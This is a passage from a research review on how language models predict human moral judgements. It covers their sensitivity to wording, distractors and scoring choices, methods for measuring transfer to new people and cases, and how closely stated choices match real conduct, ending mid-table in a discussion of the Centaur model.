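The samples don't allow a direct comparison between the effects of format and of changes to the story, although the researchers conclude that format matters more than any such change. They selected the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often, whereas about 56% of verdicts in the full collection blame the other party. Verdicts that blame the other party are by far the steadiest, so the smaller sample contains many more cases where the verdict changes easily. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on this sample.

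Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about the moral preferences of language models don't stand, because the way researchers presented the options biased the answers.

### Adding an irrelevant story or picture

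For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 short stories and 30 pictures as distractors. Each set has ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items, such as a picnic, a blank wall or a pile of garbage. They removed extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

The researchers placed the stories before 1,367 short choices between two actions, 500 everyday situations from Delphi's training data and 250 forum posts. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion weights each. They measured the change in the probability that a model gave to each answer, rather than counting flips.

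The largest shifts were in the small models. When one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B gave to that option by an average of 30 percentage points. Neutral stories must have lowered it by about 20 points, because in no model was the probability more than nine points lower after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Most of the drop therefore had little to do with unpleasantness, and any extra text seems to have disrupted Llama's answers.

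The emotional content mattered more for Gemma-3-4B. On the everyday situations, unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 points compared with neutral ones. On the forum posts, the shifts reached 28 points, but their direction varied across models. Pictures, which the researchers tested only on the short choices, generally had weaker effects than stories.

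GPT-4.1's judgements consistently shifted less than those of the small models, so these results may not generalise to larger models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and in two of the small models it made the effect larger. Letting Qwen3-4B reason first didn't help much either. In one case, it reasoned that an earlier bad experience with a roommate was a clue to the user's mood, and so to what the user would probably do. That is a poor basis for deciding what is right, but it could be a sensible way to predict someone's behaviour.

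### Picking out the facts that matter

Real situations contain many details that are irrelevant to the moral question, but most test vignettes leave them out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on both kinds of text. The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. The second used 12 new ones, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details included.

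In each experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about the vignettes. Professional philosophers also took part in the second. The respondents listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point.

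The researchers turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the softmax rule to convert the difference between two respondents' scores into the probability that one beats the other. The table gives the models' scores for identifying relevant features, with the public's score set to zero.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
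| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A score of +0.33 means GPT-4o's answer would beat the human one 58% of the time, and −0.35 means Claude's would win 41% of the time, so the reversal is real but moderate. In the second experiment, no model differed significantly from the public on giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and the philosophers didn't differ significantly from the public on any of the five points.

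The irrelevant details may not have caused the reversal. The second set of vignettes was also unpublished, so the models may have lost the benefit of having seen the cases before. The human respondents and assessors were different people, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each vignette by hand, so a stronger set of human answers would make every model look worse. Presenting each new vignette with and without its irrelevant details would separate their effect from these other explanations.

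### Rescoring MoReBench

A more favourable view of the models comes from a dispute about scoring. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for judging analyses of 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is in effect:

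score = Σ|wⱼ|cⱼ / Σ|wⱼ|

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets a criterion with positive weight or avoids one with negative weight, and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets a +3 criterion, misses a +1 criterion and avoids a −2 criterion scores 5/6, or 83%. Chiu and colleagues scored the models' intermediate reasoning this way. The models did well at avoiding harmful advice but met only about half of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another.

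Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that such scores understate what the models can do. Lazar also co-wrote the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues. Zhu and Lazar first changed the task, then the criteria.

| What the model produced | What it was compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis of the dilemma | The experts' original criteria | 70.9 (average of 13 models) |
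| Its own list of criteria | The experts' original criteria | 83.6–89.0 (three leading models) |
| An ordinary analysis of the dilemma | The experts' criteria after revision | 89.3 (average of 13 models) |

In the second row, the models had the same task as the experts. A list of criteria can include every consideration that comes to mind, but an analysis has to select some and build an argument. Considerations found only in the models' lists also outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by 2.26 to 1. Many of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, and without that category the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these extra points may not count as moral considerations.

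The third row uses the same answers as the first. Chiu and colleagues had told their experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that were too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The revision changed 44% of the criteria. Both models were also among those scored, but neither model's score rose unusually much as a result.

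The original criteria were probably too demanding. In a check by Chiu and colleagues, analyses that experts had deliberately written to a high standard averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A model can therefore fall well short of a perfect score without reasoning worse than a person.

But the revised criteria may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, met 88% of the rewritten positive criteria, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. The lists written by Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the experts' points, although its ordinary analyses scored only 54. Weak and strong models may do almost equally well because the criteria include points that apply to nearly any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and acknowledge that a model could still fail when it has to find the relevant facts itself.

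### The same cases with and without noise

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested that possibility on 1,000 generated vignettes. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each vignette with and without noise. The noise was either one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, a set of irrelevant details, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

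Kilov and colleagues compared the two lists using an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a series of numbers. For each feature in one list, they found the most similar feature in the other, then averaged these similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the eight models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but they conclude that it left the content largely intact. In several conditions, a much weaker model scored close to the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect serious failures.

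The average similarity score could easily miss smaller changes. If nine of ten features have a close match at 0.9 and the most important one has disappeared, leaving a best match of 0.5, the average is still 0.86. A better benchmark would be the similarity between two lists for the same clean vignette. The researchers stress that invariance is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that gave the same generic list for every case would pass. They also didn't ask for verdicts, and a model might list the same features with and without an unpleasant story but weigh them differently.

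### How much do people change their answers?

People's moral judgements also vary with things that arguably shouldn't matter. Participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study reversed 14% of their answers to sacrificial dilemmas within about a week, even though the wording hadn't changed. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, but those experiments measured helping, not judgement, and critics have questioned their validity. Neither Shaw and colleagues nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked people to judge the altered cases, so their results can't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

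*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people directly. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the researchers gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 people in the United States and to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing over acting. A second study with 490 people found the same.

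In the second study, the models other than GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a bias that people didn't share. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", and so recommend opposite actions.

Asking both ways gives an estimate of this bias. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and to the second 30% of the time. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they fall short by 30 percentage points. If the bias lowers both equally, it lowers each by 15 points, so the model favours reporting 55% of the time once the bias is removed. This is also the average of 40% and 70%, the rates that the two phrasings suggest separately.

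The same method can't remove omission bias, because reporting is an action in both phrasings. If a model is meant to predict people's judgements, its error is only the difference between its omission bias and theirs. *A moral Turing test* describes a related pattern, in which people more readily accept sacrificing one person to save others when the harm is impersonal. There too, the model's error is only its difference from people.

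### When is a changed verdict evidence of overfitting?

A changed verdict is weak evidence that an edit mattered if the model's answers already varied without it. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked GPT-4o the same question about the trolley problem 1,000 times. It answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. Two of these responses picked at random would fall into different categories about two-thirds of the time. For the footbridge case, where 89% of the answers were "no", two responses would differ only about 20% of the time. An experimenter who asked each question once before and once after an edit could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

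In the forum study, a model's verdict was also more likely to flip after an edit if its verdicts on the unedited post already varied, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped most often, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two figures for their flip rate, 30.2% and 54.0%. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped only 8.9% of the time.

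Newer models can give very consistent verdicts when a scenario is reworded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, wrote ten pairs of scenarios, with the same meaning within each pair, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs, with or without extra reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Madur collected no human judgements to compare with the models' verdicts.

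Comparing probabilities rather than verdicts partly avoids the problem with close calls. A model's verdict flips if its forecast that people will blame the narrator falls from 52% to 48%, even though the prediction has barely changed. A fall from 95% to 60% leaves the verdict the same, but if people's judgements haven't changed, at least one of those forecasts must be badly wrong.

A change of format needs a different check, because it may also change the question. Free-form advice doesn't require assigning blame, so if a model no longer blames the narrator in that format, its judgement of the case hasn't necessarily changed. Researchers could also test people in both formats. If people's answers change by the same amount as the model's, the model has correctly predicted the effect of the format.

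A model is probably relying on wording if it answers the original case consistently but judges a new version differently, even though the new version asks the same question and people's judgements don't change. To call this overfitting, researchers also need evidence that the wording predicted the answers in the training data. They could use the forum posts to look for it. Suppose a model predicts readers' votes well when a post contains the forum's usual phrases and much worse when the same story appears without them, although new readers judge both versions alike. The model would then have learned to associate those phrases with the forum's typical verdicts, and its accuracy on ordinary posts would overstate how well it predicts people's judgements of the same events described elsewhere.

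## How is transfer to new people, new cases and real conduct measured?

Researchers measure transfer by leaving a whole group of answers out of the training data and testing the model on that group. They might leave out one country to test transfer to new people, or one kind of dilemma to test transfer to new cases. The most thorough comparison of simple and flexible models concerns lotteries, where the flexible models made more very large errors. Tests on moral choices are smaller, and only a few experiments compare what people say they would do with what they actually do.

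### What each split tests

If 1,000 people each judge the same 100 dilemmas, they make 100,000 decisions. When a researcher holds back a random fifth of these for testing, the training data still contains about 800 answers to every dilemma and about 80 from every person, so even a lookup table would do well on the test.

| What the researcher holds back | What a good score shows | What remains untested |
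|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | The model can fill in missing answers from familiar people to familiar dilemmas | New people and new dilemmas |
| Whole persons | It can predict new people from the same source | New dilemmas |
| Whole dilemmas | It can predict new versions of familiar dilemmas | Dilemmas with no close neighbour in the training data |
| Whole feature combinations, such as every child crossing on red | It combines known features roughly as people do | New features |
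| Whole countries | It can predict people in other countries | New dilemmas |

Random splits are an even easier test when people answer the same question more than once, as in the kidney experiments, because one person's answers to one question often end up in both the training data and the test data.

A researcher can also hold back people and dilemmas together. With 200 people and 20 dilemmas held back, 64,000 decisions remain for training. The rest form three test sets: 16,000 decisions by new people on familiar dilemmas, 16,000 by familiar people on new dilemmas, and 4,000 by new people on new dilemmas. If the model is right 78% of the time on the first set, 66% on the second and 65% on the third, new dilemmas lower its accuracy much more than new people do.

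Withholding a combination of features from training tests whether the model has separated two considerations that usually occur together, such as a pedestrian being a child and crossing on green. If a few children in the data cross on red, the researcher can withhold those cases and compare the model's predictions for them with people's recorded answers. In the Moral Machine fits, whole dilemmas were withheld, but no type of comparison was withheld entirely.

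The precision of these tests depends on how many groups the researcher holds out, as well as on the number of answers. Ten million answers from five countries let the researcher measure a model's error in each country very precisely, but they provide only five examples of how well it does in a new country.

### Three measures of transfer

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, provide a general way to compare models. They call each source of data a domain, which may be a group of participants, a set of options or a way of framing the question. Suppose a researcher trains a model on domains T and gets the prediction rule f_T. Its average loss on the data S_d from a new domain d is e(f_T, S_d). There are three measures:

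Transfer error = e(f_T, S_d)

Normalised transfer error = e(f_T, S_d) / minₘ e(f_d^m, S_d)

Transfer deterioration = e(f_T, S_d) / e(f_d, S_d)

Here f_d is the rule that the same kind of model learns when trained on the new domain, and m runs over all the kinds of model in the comparison. Normalised transfer error compares the transferred model with the best fit that any of them can achieve in the new domain. Transfer deterioration compares it with the same kind of model trained on that domain, which indicates how much the researcher would gain by collecting new data and retraining. Andrews and colleagues introduced the name "normalised transfer error" in 2023 and changed it to "transfer shortfall" in the 2025 version.

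In an invented example, a researcher trains a choice model and a neural network on moral dilemmas about cars, then tests them on dilemmas about lifeboats. Both types of dilemma vary the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they broke a safety rule. The best achievable error on the lifeboat dilemmas is 0.18.

| | Choice model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Error when trained on lifeboat answers | 0.20 | 0.18 |
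| Error when trained on car answers | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Normalised transfer error | 0.24 / 0.18 = 1.33 | 0.31 / 0.18 = 1.72 |
| Transfer deterioration | 0.24 / 0.20 = 1.20 | 0.31 / 0.18 = 1.72 |

The network is better if the researcher can collect lifeboat answers, and the choice model is better otherwise. New answers would reduce the network's error by 42% and the choice model's by 17%.

The ratios understate the difference between the two models because they include unavoidable error. Subtracting that error (0.18) leaves 0.06 for the choice model and 0.13 for the network, which is more than twice as much.

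### The forecast interval

A single transfer result may be lucky or unlucky. Andrews and colleagues therefore collect data from n domains, train a model on each one and test it on each of the others, which gives n(n − 1) errors. They sort these and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as a forecast interval for the error in a domain that nobody has observed yet. More generally, if the limits are the percentiles 1 − τ and τ and each model trains on r domains, the new error will fall within the interval with a probability of at least:

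(2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1)

With 44 domains, one training domain and τ = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. The 2023 version of the paper guaranteed only 81% for the same interval.

The guarantee is much weaker with few domains. With five moral datasets, it would be only 60% for the same percentiles, and only 67% even for an interval from the smallest observed error to the largest.

The formula also holds only if the domains are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes the new domain from the others. Andrews and colleagues relax this assumption by letting some kinds of domain be up to Γ times more or less common in the new setting than in the collection. The interval then becomes wider, and n + 1 in the formula becomes n + Γ². With 44 domains and Γ = 3, the guarantee falls from 86% to 73%. There is no obvious way to choose Γ when moving from a web survey to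 a hospital ward.

### Simple and flexible models of lottery choices

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to choices between a gamble and a sure payment. Predicting these choices is similar to predicting moral ones, since in both cases people respond to a few listed features and disagree with one another. Participants stated the sure payment they considered equal in value to a gamble with two possible prizes. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, with between 72 and 8,906 answers per group.

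The researchers tested two economic models and two flexible ones. Expected utility has one adjustable parameter, for risk aversion. Cumulative prospect theory has four, which describe how people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The flexible models were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases its predictions on similar lotteries in the training data.

When models were trained and tested on answers from the same group, both flexible models beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. The table gives the forecast intervals for models trained on one group and tested on another.

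| Model | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

Expected utility, the least accurate of these models within a group, has the lowest upper limit on transfer. The random forest still predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of training and test groups, but it occasionally predicted very badly, with an error up to 32.8 times prospect theory's.

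Some of these bad predictions came from unsuitable training data. In three of the groups, every lottery offered the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. These groups were the training data in 129 of the 1,892 pairs. A simple decision tree estimated the random forest's error at 5.47 times prospect theory's in those pairs and 1.43 times in the others. The interval's upper limit of 6.42 is the 95th percentile, and the 129 pairs are 6.8% of the total, so these three groups could explain much of why the limit is so high. Training on three groups at a time narrowed the random forest's interval considerably, though the economic models still transferred better.

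Andrews and colleagues doubt that overfitting is the main reason the flexible models transferred poorly. One of the 14 papers covered 30 countries and used the same 28 lotteries almost everywhere. When the researchers transferred models between these countries, the intervals for raw transfer error were nearly indistinguishable, and no model's interval for normalised error extended much above 1.25. If the flexible models had been learning quirks of particular groups, they should have done badly in this test too. The researchers then treated each of 24 shared lotteries as its own domain, so that models had to predict answers to unfamiliar lotteries. The economic models' advantage was larger in this test than in the main analysis.

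For example, suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and a decision tree is trained only on that valuation. It will predict $3 for every lottery, including one that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, which nobody should value at less than $10. Expected utility can fit the first valuation just as well, and it then predicts a little under $11 for the second lottery.

The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to the range of answers it can fit. With only four, prospect theory can approximate a very wide range of answers to lotteries with two prizes. Researchers also can't rely on accuracy within the training group to choose a flexible model's settings. Andrews and colleagues found that choosing them by cross-validation within that group made transfer worse than leaving them at their default values.

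The lottery results suggest that a network trained on varied car dilemmas may predict new people's judgements well on similar dilemmas but badly on lifeboat dilemmas. They are weaker evidence that a simple moral model would do better on lifeboat dilemmas. Economists designed expected utility and prospect theory to relate choices across different lotteries, but a moral model that adds up weights for features such as "child" and "red signal" may not capture what different kinds of dilemma have in common.

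A simple model can also fail badly when a feature's effect reverses in a new context. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied how judgements depend on the role of the person who must act. When they moved a trolley problem into a more familiar context with the same structure, the effect of that role reversed. A choice model with one fixed weight for the role would predict the wrong direction in the new context, however precise the estimate of that weight in the old one.

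### New scenarios about familiar actions

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions for new moral scenarios, but the test is small and the scenarios are close to the training data. The dataset has 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions. The 101 participants each judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support". That gives only about 17 answers per scenario, so a recorded share near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

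Their method first groups scenarios about the same action by how people judged them. For example, it puts a scenario in which a farmer shoots a stranger approaching his barn at night with other killings that most people support. A language model then lists features that distinguish the groups, such as "armed attacker", and marks which scenarios have them. The method learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a held-out scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common judgement.

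For each test, the researchers held back two scenarios and trained the method on the other 48 about the same action, so they never tested it on a new action. The features also appear to come from groups that included the held-out scenarios, which would leak some information about the test cases into training.

Morlat and colleagues report that the method matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, twice the rate of language models asked directly. Some of that advantage comes from models that failed to answer in the required format. In the appendix, scores for the direct answers average about 44%, apparently because unusable answers count as matches. One model scores 100% on euthanasia with a prompt that never produced a usable answer. Subtracting the unusable answers brings the average down to 30%, half the method's rate.

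Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest of the three language models, always gave a usable answer. The table compares its direct answers with the method's results when the method used the same model. The ranges cover results from different prompts.

| Action | Method of Morlat and colleagues | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 90–92% | 54% |
| Stealing | 76–82% | 30–36% |
| Euthanasia | 62–76% | 10–24% |
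| Illegal protest | 52–56% | 58–68% |
| Lying to support someone | 30–40% | 56–60% |
| Lying for self-interest | 26–36% | 42–46% |

On average, the method was right about 59% of the time and the direct answers about 45%. But the method did worse on three of the six actions, and on lying for self-interest it was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. With 50 scenarios per action, a score of 60% has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could easily explain the gaps for illegal protest but not the largest gaps.

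The method also had an advantage over the direct answers because it learned from people's judgements of 48 similar scenarios. A fairer baseline would use the same judgements to always predict the most common verdict for each action. If most people supported nearly all the protective killings, that baseline would score around 90% too. A stricter test would train on five actions and predict the sixth, but the method would need changes first, since it learns separate groups and features for each action.

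### New topics and new countries

A classifier of moral values labels the concerns a text expresses, such as fairness or loyalty. A researcher can test it across topics by training it on posts about several subjects and measuring its accuracy on a subject left out of training. Accuracy may drop because the new posts express loyalty in different words, or because they express it less often. If 30% of posts about immigration express loyalty but only 5% of posts about climate do, a classifier trained on immigration may apply the label too often to climate posts, even though it recognises the wording.

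Different annotators may also have labelled the two subjects, in which case the test combines the effect of changing the subject with that of changing the annotators. Having one group label a sample of both subjects would separate these effects. Training a second classifier on the new subject would show how much of the remaining error comes from transfer and how much from the new subject being hard to label.

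Tests across countries have a similar problem, because the people differ and translation can also change the wording. If a researcher holds back only one country, the model can still learn from others with similar preferences. Holding back one of the three clusters of countries that Awad and colleagues found would be a harder test.

Normalised error can make a large difference in moral choices between countries look small. Suppose 72% of people in one country would save the younger of two patients, compared with 60% in another. A model that predicts 72% for the second country has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.12² = 0.254 on individual answers. The best possible error there is 0.240, so the normalised error is only 1.06, although the forecast is 12 percentage points too high. Researchers who care about the share of people who choose each option should measure the error in that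 share directly.

### From stated choices to real conduct

A model can pass all these tests and still predict only what people say. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas with a choice they believed was real. First, 192 students answered a set of these dilemmas online (Association for Psychological Science, *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*). One dilemma asked whether they would push a man through a locked window to his death to let five children escape from a fire (British Psychological Society, *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*).

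A week or two later, the participants came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five mice would get a painful shock after 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Another group only imagined the same situation and said what they would do.

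The answers to the online dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button, although they did predict aspects of how people felt and thought about the decision. People who imagined the mouse dilemma were twice as likely to choose not to save the five mice as people who faced it. A model trained on the imagined choices could therefore be very accurate on held-out answers and still predict twice as many refusals as occurred.

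The failure to predict individuals is harder to interpret because the laboratory choice was real rather than imagined, and its victims were mice that would get a shock rather than people who would die. The group that imagined the mouse dilemma helps to separate these two changes. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people in that group who favoured judging acts by their outcomes were more likely to say they would press the button. There was no such association in the laboratory.

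This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that it matters whether the choice is real. An association can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if its true strength is the same in both, so researchers need to test the difference between the groups directly. With about 190 people, an estimated correlation also has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 in each direction, so a study of that size can miss a weak relationship.

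In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford replied that the mouse study was not the first such comparison, and cited their own earlier work. In the second of their 2014 experiments, participants judged real decisions that people were making in the laboratory.

A later experiment with human victims found a closer link between hypothetical answers and real conduct than the mouse study did. According to *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early abstract of the later experiment, 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and giving the shock to a third person instead. The victims were confederates of the experimenters, but the pain was real. The newer abstract, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" what people did. The mouse study's result may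 therefore partly reflect the change from people to mice.

Physical closeness did not significantly affect the real choices. A model trained on answers to the lever and footbridge dilemmas would probably give physical contact a large weight, which would not have helped it predict these choices. But a shock is far less serious than a death, so the experiment can't show whether closeness would matter when lives are at stake.

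Stated choices can also overstate how kindly people treat one another. Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap* describes a study in which most people said they would never give someone a painful shock for a little money, yet many did so when the choice was real. In both this study and the mouse experiment, people were more willing to cause a shock than hypothetical answers suggested. These results don't justify a standard correction for all hypothetical answers, because participants in the mouse experiment were sparing other animals, while those in this study were earning money.

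More realistic vignettes might narrow the gap between stated choices and real conduct. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* presents dilemmas drawn from historic events, which participants found more plausible than trolley problems and spent longer considering. It also criticises the usual reliance on a few very similar cases, which makes it doubtful that results generalise. But even if participants take realistic vignettes more seriously, they are still only stating a choice and don't bear its consequences.

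How researchers label the choices can also cause a problem. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects to counting every decision to act as utilitarian and every decision to do nothing as deontological, meaning based on duties or rules. A person may do nothing to avoid responsibility, one of the motives participants gave in the experiment with human victims. A predictive model can avoid this problem by forecasting whether someone will act, without assuming a reason.

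In that experiment, each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the harm more evenly among the possible victims. Ordinary vignettes leave out this consideration. A model given only the current options would treat the second choice as a repeat of the first and the switch as noise. It might predict many of the switches if its inputs also included who received the first shock.

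## Which kinds of training carry over to new moral cases?

Training on a wide variety of human choices seems the most promising way to predict people's judgements in new moral cases, although the main evidence is a single comparison between language models. Training on a moral theory can change how a model answers similar dilemmas, but applying a theory is a different task from predicting what people will judge. Rewarding good arguments made one small model more consistent but not more accurate. A model should need fewer examples if it represents acts as similar when people see them as similar, but the evidence comes from short descriptions of acts.

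| What the model learns from | Moral test | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in 160 psychology experiments | Moral Machine dilemmas | The subject, though the task is still to predict people's choices |
| Dilemmas with labels based on a moral theory | More dilemmas from the same collection | Only the cases |
| Ideal play in games about money | Questions about self-driving cars | The subject and the stakes |
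| Arguments about dilemmas from novels | Dilemmas with the options swapped, advice posts and fables | The type of question |
| Ratings of acts, plus human-like similarities between them | Other acts from the same set | Only the acts |

### Centaur's training and tests

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, the model that later responded to only some of the edits in Schröder's reworded vignettes. To make it, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and any feedback, and calculated the loss only on the choices.

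The fine-tuning left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, the corrected output is:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has eight columns, L₂ has eight rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The added weights number about 105 million, or 0.15% of Llama's. That is still roughly ten for each recorded choice, so Centaur could in principle memorise a great deal. Binz and colleagues made only one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

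They then tested Centaur on material increasingly unlike its training data. The scores below are average cross-entropies, so lower is better. The cognitive models are established psychological models of each task.

| Test | What is new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same experiments | The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A treasure hunt with magic carpets instead of spaceships | The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
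| A gambling task with three options instead of two | The structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | The subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama. Each cognitive model used one set of weights for everybody, while Centaur could adjust its predictions using a person's earlier choices. Some of its advantage may therefore come from predicting individuals, which a simple model can also do with partial pooling.

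Both the human data and the size of the original model seem to matter. Versions of Llama that other developers fine-tuned for conversation or reasoning predicted people's choices no better than Llama itself. A smaller version of Centaur, made by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama on the same data, did well on experiments close to its training data but generalised less reliably to new ones.

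### The test on moral dilemmas

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six further kinds of experiment, including the Moral Machine, where they report that its loss was significantly lower than Llama's (t = −103.54). The t-statistic is this large partly because there were so many answers, about 90,700 if they used the same type of test as for the logical reasoning questions. On that assumption, the average improvement was about 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for new people in familiar experiments and 0.23 for logical reasoning.

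This is good evidence that the training helped, but not that Centaur learned anything about morality. A model can also reduce its cross-entropy by becoming less confident about dilemmas that divide people, without changing which option it predicts for any of them.

Llama is also a weak baseline for this test. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with other language models, but not with a choice model fitted to moral dilemmas. On other Moral Machine data, a choice model with well-chosen extra features matched a neural network trained on millions of answers. It is unknown whether Centaur can match either of them. In one of the six extra tests, which involved a long sequence of decisions, Centaur did not differ significantly from Llama (p = 0.144).

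Sources disagree about whether moral dilemmas were in the training data. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the lead institute's description of the project, lists them among the contents of Psych-101. But Binz and colleagues state that the dataset contained no moral decision-making experiments of this kind, and the list of tasks in their preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), includes none that is obviously moral. The institute's description is probably mistaken, but if it is right, the Moral Machine test was closer to the training data than it appears.

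Llama itself could easily have met the Moral Machine before. The results appeared in 2018 and received wide coverage, years before Meta trained Llama 3.1. Binz and colleagues did check for contamination, using a method that follows how well a model predicts a text as it reads. They fitted this curve to the running total of the log-probabilities:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

A model that has memorised a text can easily predict the rest of it after processing the beginning, so the curve flattens early and B is high. None of the Psych-101 experiments reached the warning level. However, Binz and colleagues describe this check only for Psych-101, which doesn't include the Moral Machine. The check also tests for memorised wording, so it wouldn't detect that a model had learned from its training text that most people prefer to save children.

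Contamination would have helped Llama as well as Centaur, so it can't directly explain the difference between them. But fine-tuning may have trained Centaur to predict choices using material about the Moral Machine that was already in Llama's training data. Testing both models on unpublished dilemmas would show whether the improvement depends on that material.

### Does Centaur use the task or the history of choices?

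Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs input that identifies the task. They chose the four tasks on which it had done best, none of which involved moral choice. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens and press one key to plant a tree or another key to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the input in three ways.

| Altered input | What Centaur could still read | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
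|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Descriptions of each trial, the choices and any feedback | 4 of 4 |
| A command always to output the letter J | The same | 4 of 4 |
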